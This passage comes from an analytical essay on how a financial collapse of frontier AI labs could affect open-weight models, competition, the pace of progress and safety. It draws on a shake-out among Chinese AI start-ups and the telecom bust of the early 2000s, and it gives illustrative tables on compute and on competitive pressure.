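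Artificial Analysis also compared the leader with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, which had not yet released the weights. The gap widened from 3 points to 12 when a new version of the index replaced the old one. The older tests may have understated how far behind open models were. Because the new tests are harder, the wider gap does not mean that open models suddenly fell behind.

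A failed lab's customers could move to a free model and keep working, perhaps with worse results. That makes a failure less harmful, but free models also make it harder for the surviving labs to profit. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* explains that if a leading lab started to make large profits, another company could rent some chips, run a free model behind a good interface and charge less. In July, Kimi K3 scored within three points of the leader at about a third of the cost per task. After a sector-wide closure, surplus chips would make such competition even cheaper, so the remaining developers might still be unable to raise their prices much.

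Someone still has to pay to train free models, and a start-up that has lost its investors can't. A cloud company has a better reason to continue, because it can give away a model and sell the computing power to run it. Forlini reports that Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December 2026. If only cloud companies and Chinese developers kept releasing new free models, today's would still be available, but they would become outdated as quickly as any others.

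### The Chinese shake-out

By 2024 investors were calling six Chinese AI start-ups the "tigers". Two of them soon gave up trying to train the largest models.

| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| 01.AI | Worth more than $1 billion in 2023; stopped training the largest models in early 2025 |
| Baichuan | Raised 5 billion yuan (about $690 million) in 2024; turned to medical AI in 2025 |
| Zhipu, now Z.ai | Raised about $560 million by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
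| MiniMax | Raised about $620 million by listing in Hong Kong a day later |
| Moonshot | Raised $500 million around the end of 2025 |
| StepFun | Raised more than 5 billion yuan (about $720 million) in January 2026 |

Kai-Fu Lee, who founded 01.AI, decided that only large technology companies could afford to keep training ever larger models. Some of his researchers moved to Alibaba, and 01.AI began selling business software built around DeepSeek's free models. Baichuan built a medical model on one of Alibaba's.

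Neither company went bankrupt. They stopped training large models themselves and built their businesses on free ones instead, and a struggling American lab could do the same. Other Chinese developers kept advancing despite the shake-out. In July 2026, about 18 months after 01.AI's retreat, Moonshot and Z.ai were among the six labs that scored above 50 on the Intelligence Index.

This episode is good evidence about what happens when a few labs drop out and others can still raise money. It is weak evidence about OpenAI because the sums were so small. The four companies that kept going raised about $2.4 billion in the deals listed above, which OpenAI would burn in less than three weeks. 01.AI and Baichuan also had no compute contracts large enough for their withdrawal to hurt suppliers. Because investors were still backing the other four, the episode provides almost no evidence about what would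 happen if funding dried up across the sector.

### The telecom bust

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. They built far more than customers needed at the time, and many went bankrupt after 2000. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. In 2005 an Indian company paid $130 million for an undersea network that had cost Tyco more than $2 billion.

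The new owners had little debt and could sell capacity cheaply, and the internet kept growing on the cables even though the people who first paid for them had been ruined. In the United States, the wholesale price of sending one megabit per second fell from roughly $675 a month in 2000 to $75 in 2005. YouTube started that year, and Google was already looking for unused fibre to buy.

New owners could buy AI data centres just as cheaply, but the chips inside would lose value faster than fibre, which can carry traffic for decades. If each year's new chips provide 40% more computing for the same money, a chip that sits idle for two years loses about half its earning power. The buildings and power connections last much longer and may be the most useful things a failed AI company's suppliers leave behind.

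After the telecom bust, video sites needed only cheap fibre, because the internet's underlying technology did not have to be reinvented every year. A glut of chips would similarly help companies that use existing models, but training better models would still require new spending on research. The telecom bust is therefore a better guide to whether people would keep using AI than to whether AI would keep improving.

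### AI can succeed while its pioneers fail

The telecom bust fits Smith's argument that the AI industry could thrive even if OpenAI didn't. He asked current and former OpenAI staff about the company's high costs, its dependence on other companies' infrastructure and the similarity of rival products. They replied that none of it mattered because OpenAI would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

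Smith compares this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies the bet. The bet works as a business plan only if being first, perhaps by a single day, wins everything permanently. The record so far supports Smith, because rivals have overtaken each leader since GPT-4 within a few months. A system that could rapidly improve itself might break that pattern, but OpenAI would have to build it before running out of money and before Google or Anthropic built one.

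### Would progress slow down?

If only OpenAI failed, progress would probably slow very little. Its rivals would hire many of its researchers and could rent its chips, and labs would duplicate less of the work they now do in secret. But the field would lose an independent set of ideas, and the remaining labs would feel less pressure to move quickly. Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were also releasing theirs. That pace shows how hard the companies compete, though not all of it was progress, since Neon scored just one point more than the Gemini model before it.

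A sector-wide closure is different because it would reduce the money for new chips. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped, and Google, Meta and SpaceX took over all their computing power. The three would start with 1.9 times the computing power they had before. If that total then grew by 50% a year, they would have about 2.9 times their original computing power after one year. Had their computing power tripled every year without the closure, they would have had 3 times as much by then.

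| Years after the closure | Without a closure | With a closure and pooled chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 4.3 |

In this example, the survivors would be better off for almost a year and then fall further and further behind, because they would gain the failed labs' chips only once, but lower spending would hold them back every year until investors return. The growth rates are guesses, and the example overstates the survivors' gain, because they would need some of the chips to serve the failed labs' customers, and other companies would rent many of the rest.

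More efficient methods could make up for some of the lost computing power. Researchers with less of it have more reason to look for such methods, and the best people could gather at two or three surviving labs. But finding these methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments. Experiments used most of OpenAI's research computing capacity in 2024, according to Epoch AI. I expect that a long funding drought across the sector would noticeably slow progress, while a short one might not slow it at all.

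### Would fewer developers be safer?

A lab risks less by being careful when it has fewer rivals. If it delays a model for three months to test it, and each rival independently has a 20% chance of overtaking it in that time, then the chance that at least one does so is lower with fewer rivals.

| Number of rivals | Chance that at least one overtakes |
|---|---|
| 4 | 59% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 1 | 20% |

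If only OpenAI dropped out, each of the other labs would have three rivals instead of four, which hardly changes the decision. The pressure would fall much more if only two developers were left. But two evenly matched companies may watch each other more closely and treat every release as a threat, so the real effect could be smaller than in the example or even go the other way. The table also leaves out Chinese developers, who would remain.

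Governments would find two or three developers easier to oversee than five or six. They would have fewer safety frameworks to read and fewer data centres to inspect, and the companies could agree on a joint pause more easily. This would help most with new frontier models and do little about free models that people have already downloaded.

However, a few companies would have much more power. If Google took over all of OpenAI's computing power, it would have 54% of what the five developers used at the end of 2025, or 74% if it took over Anthropic's as well. Google would also own the chips, the models and many of the products people use to access the models, so a customer or small developer in a dispute with Google would have few alternatives.

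Outside checks would weaken as well. A researcher who resigns over safety is in a stronger position when another lab is hiring, and a business can leave a careless supplier only if another supplier exists. Rivals also check each other's work, as in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. A government that depended on one developer for its military or public services might hesitate to punish it. And if most of the economy ran on one company's models, a hidden flaw in them could cause problems in many industries at once.

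Which companies survive also affects who controls frontier AI. OpenAI has a nonprofit and Anthropic has a trust that are meant to hold them to a public purpose. These arrangements have many weaknesses, but Google and Meta have nothing like them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes at Google's parent company, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX. If a sector-wide funding closure removed OpenAI and Anthropic, these four people could have the final say over most of the remaining US frontier AI development.
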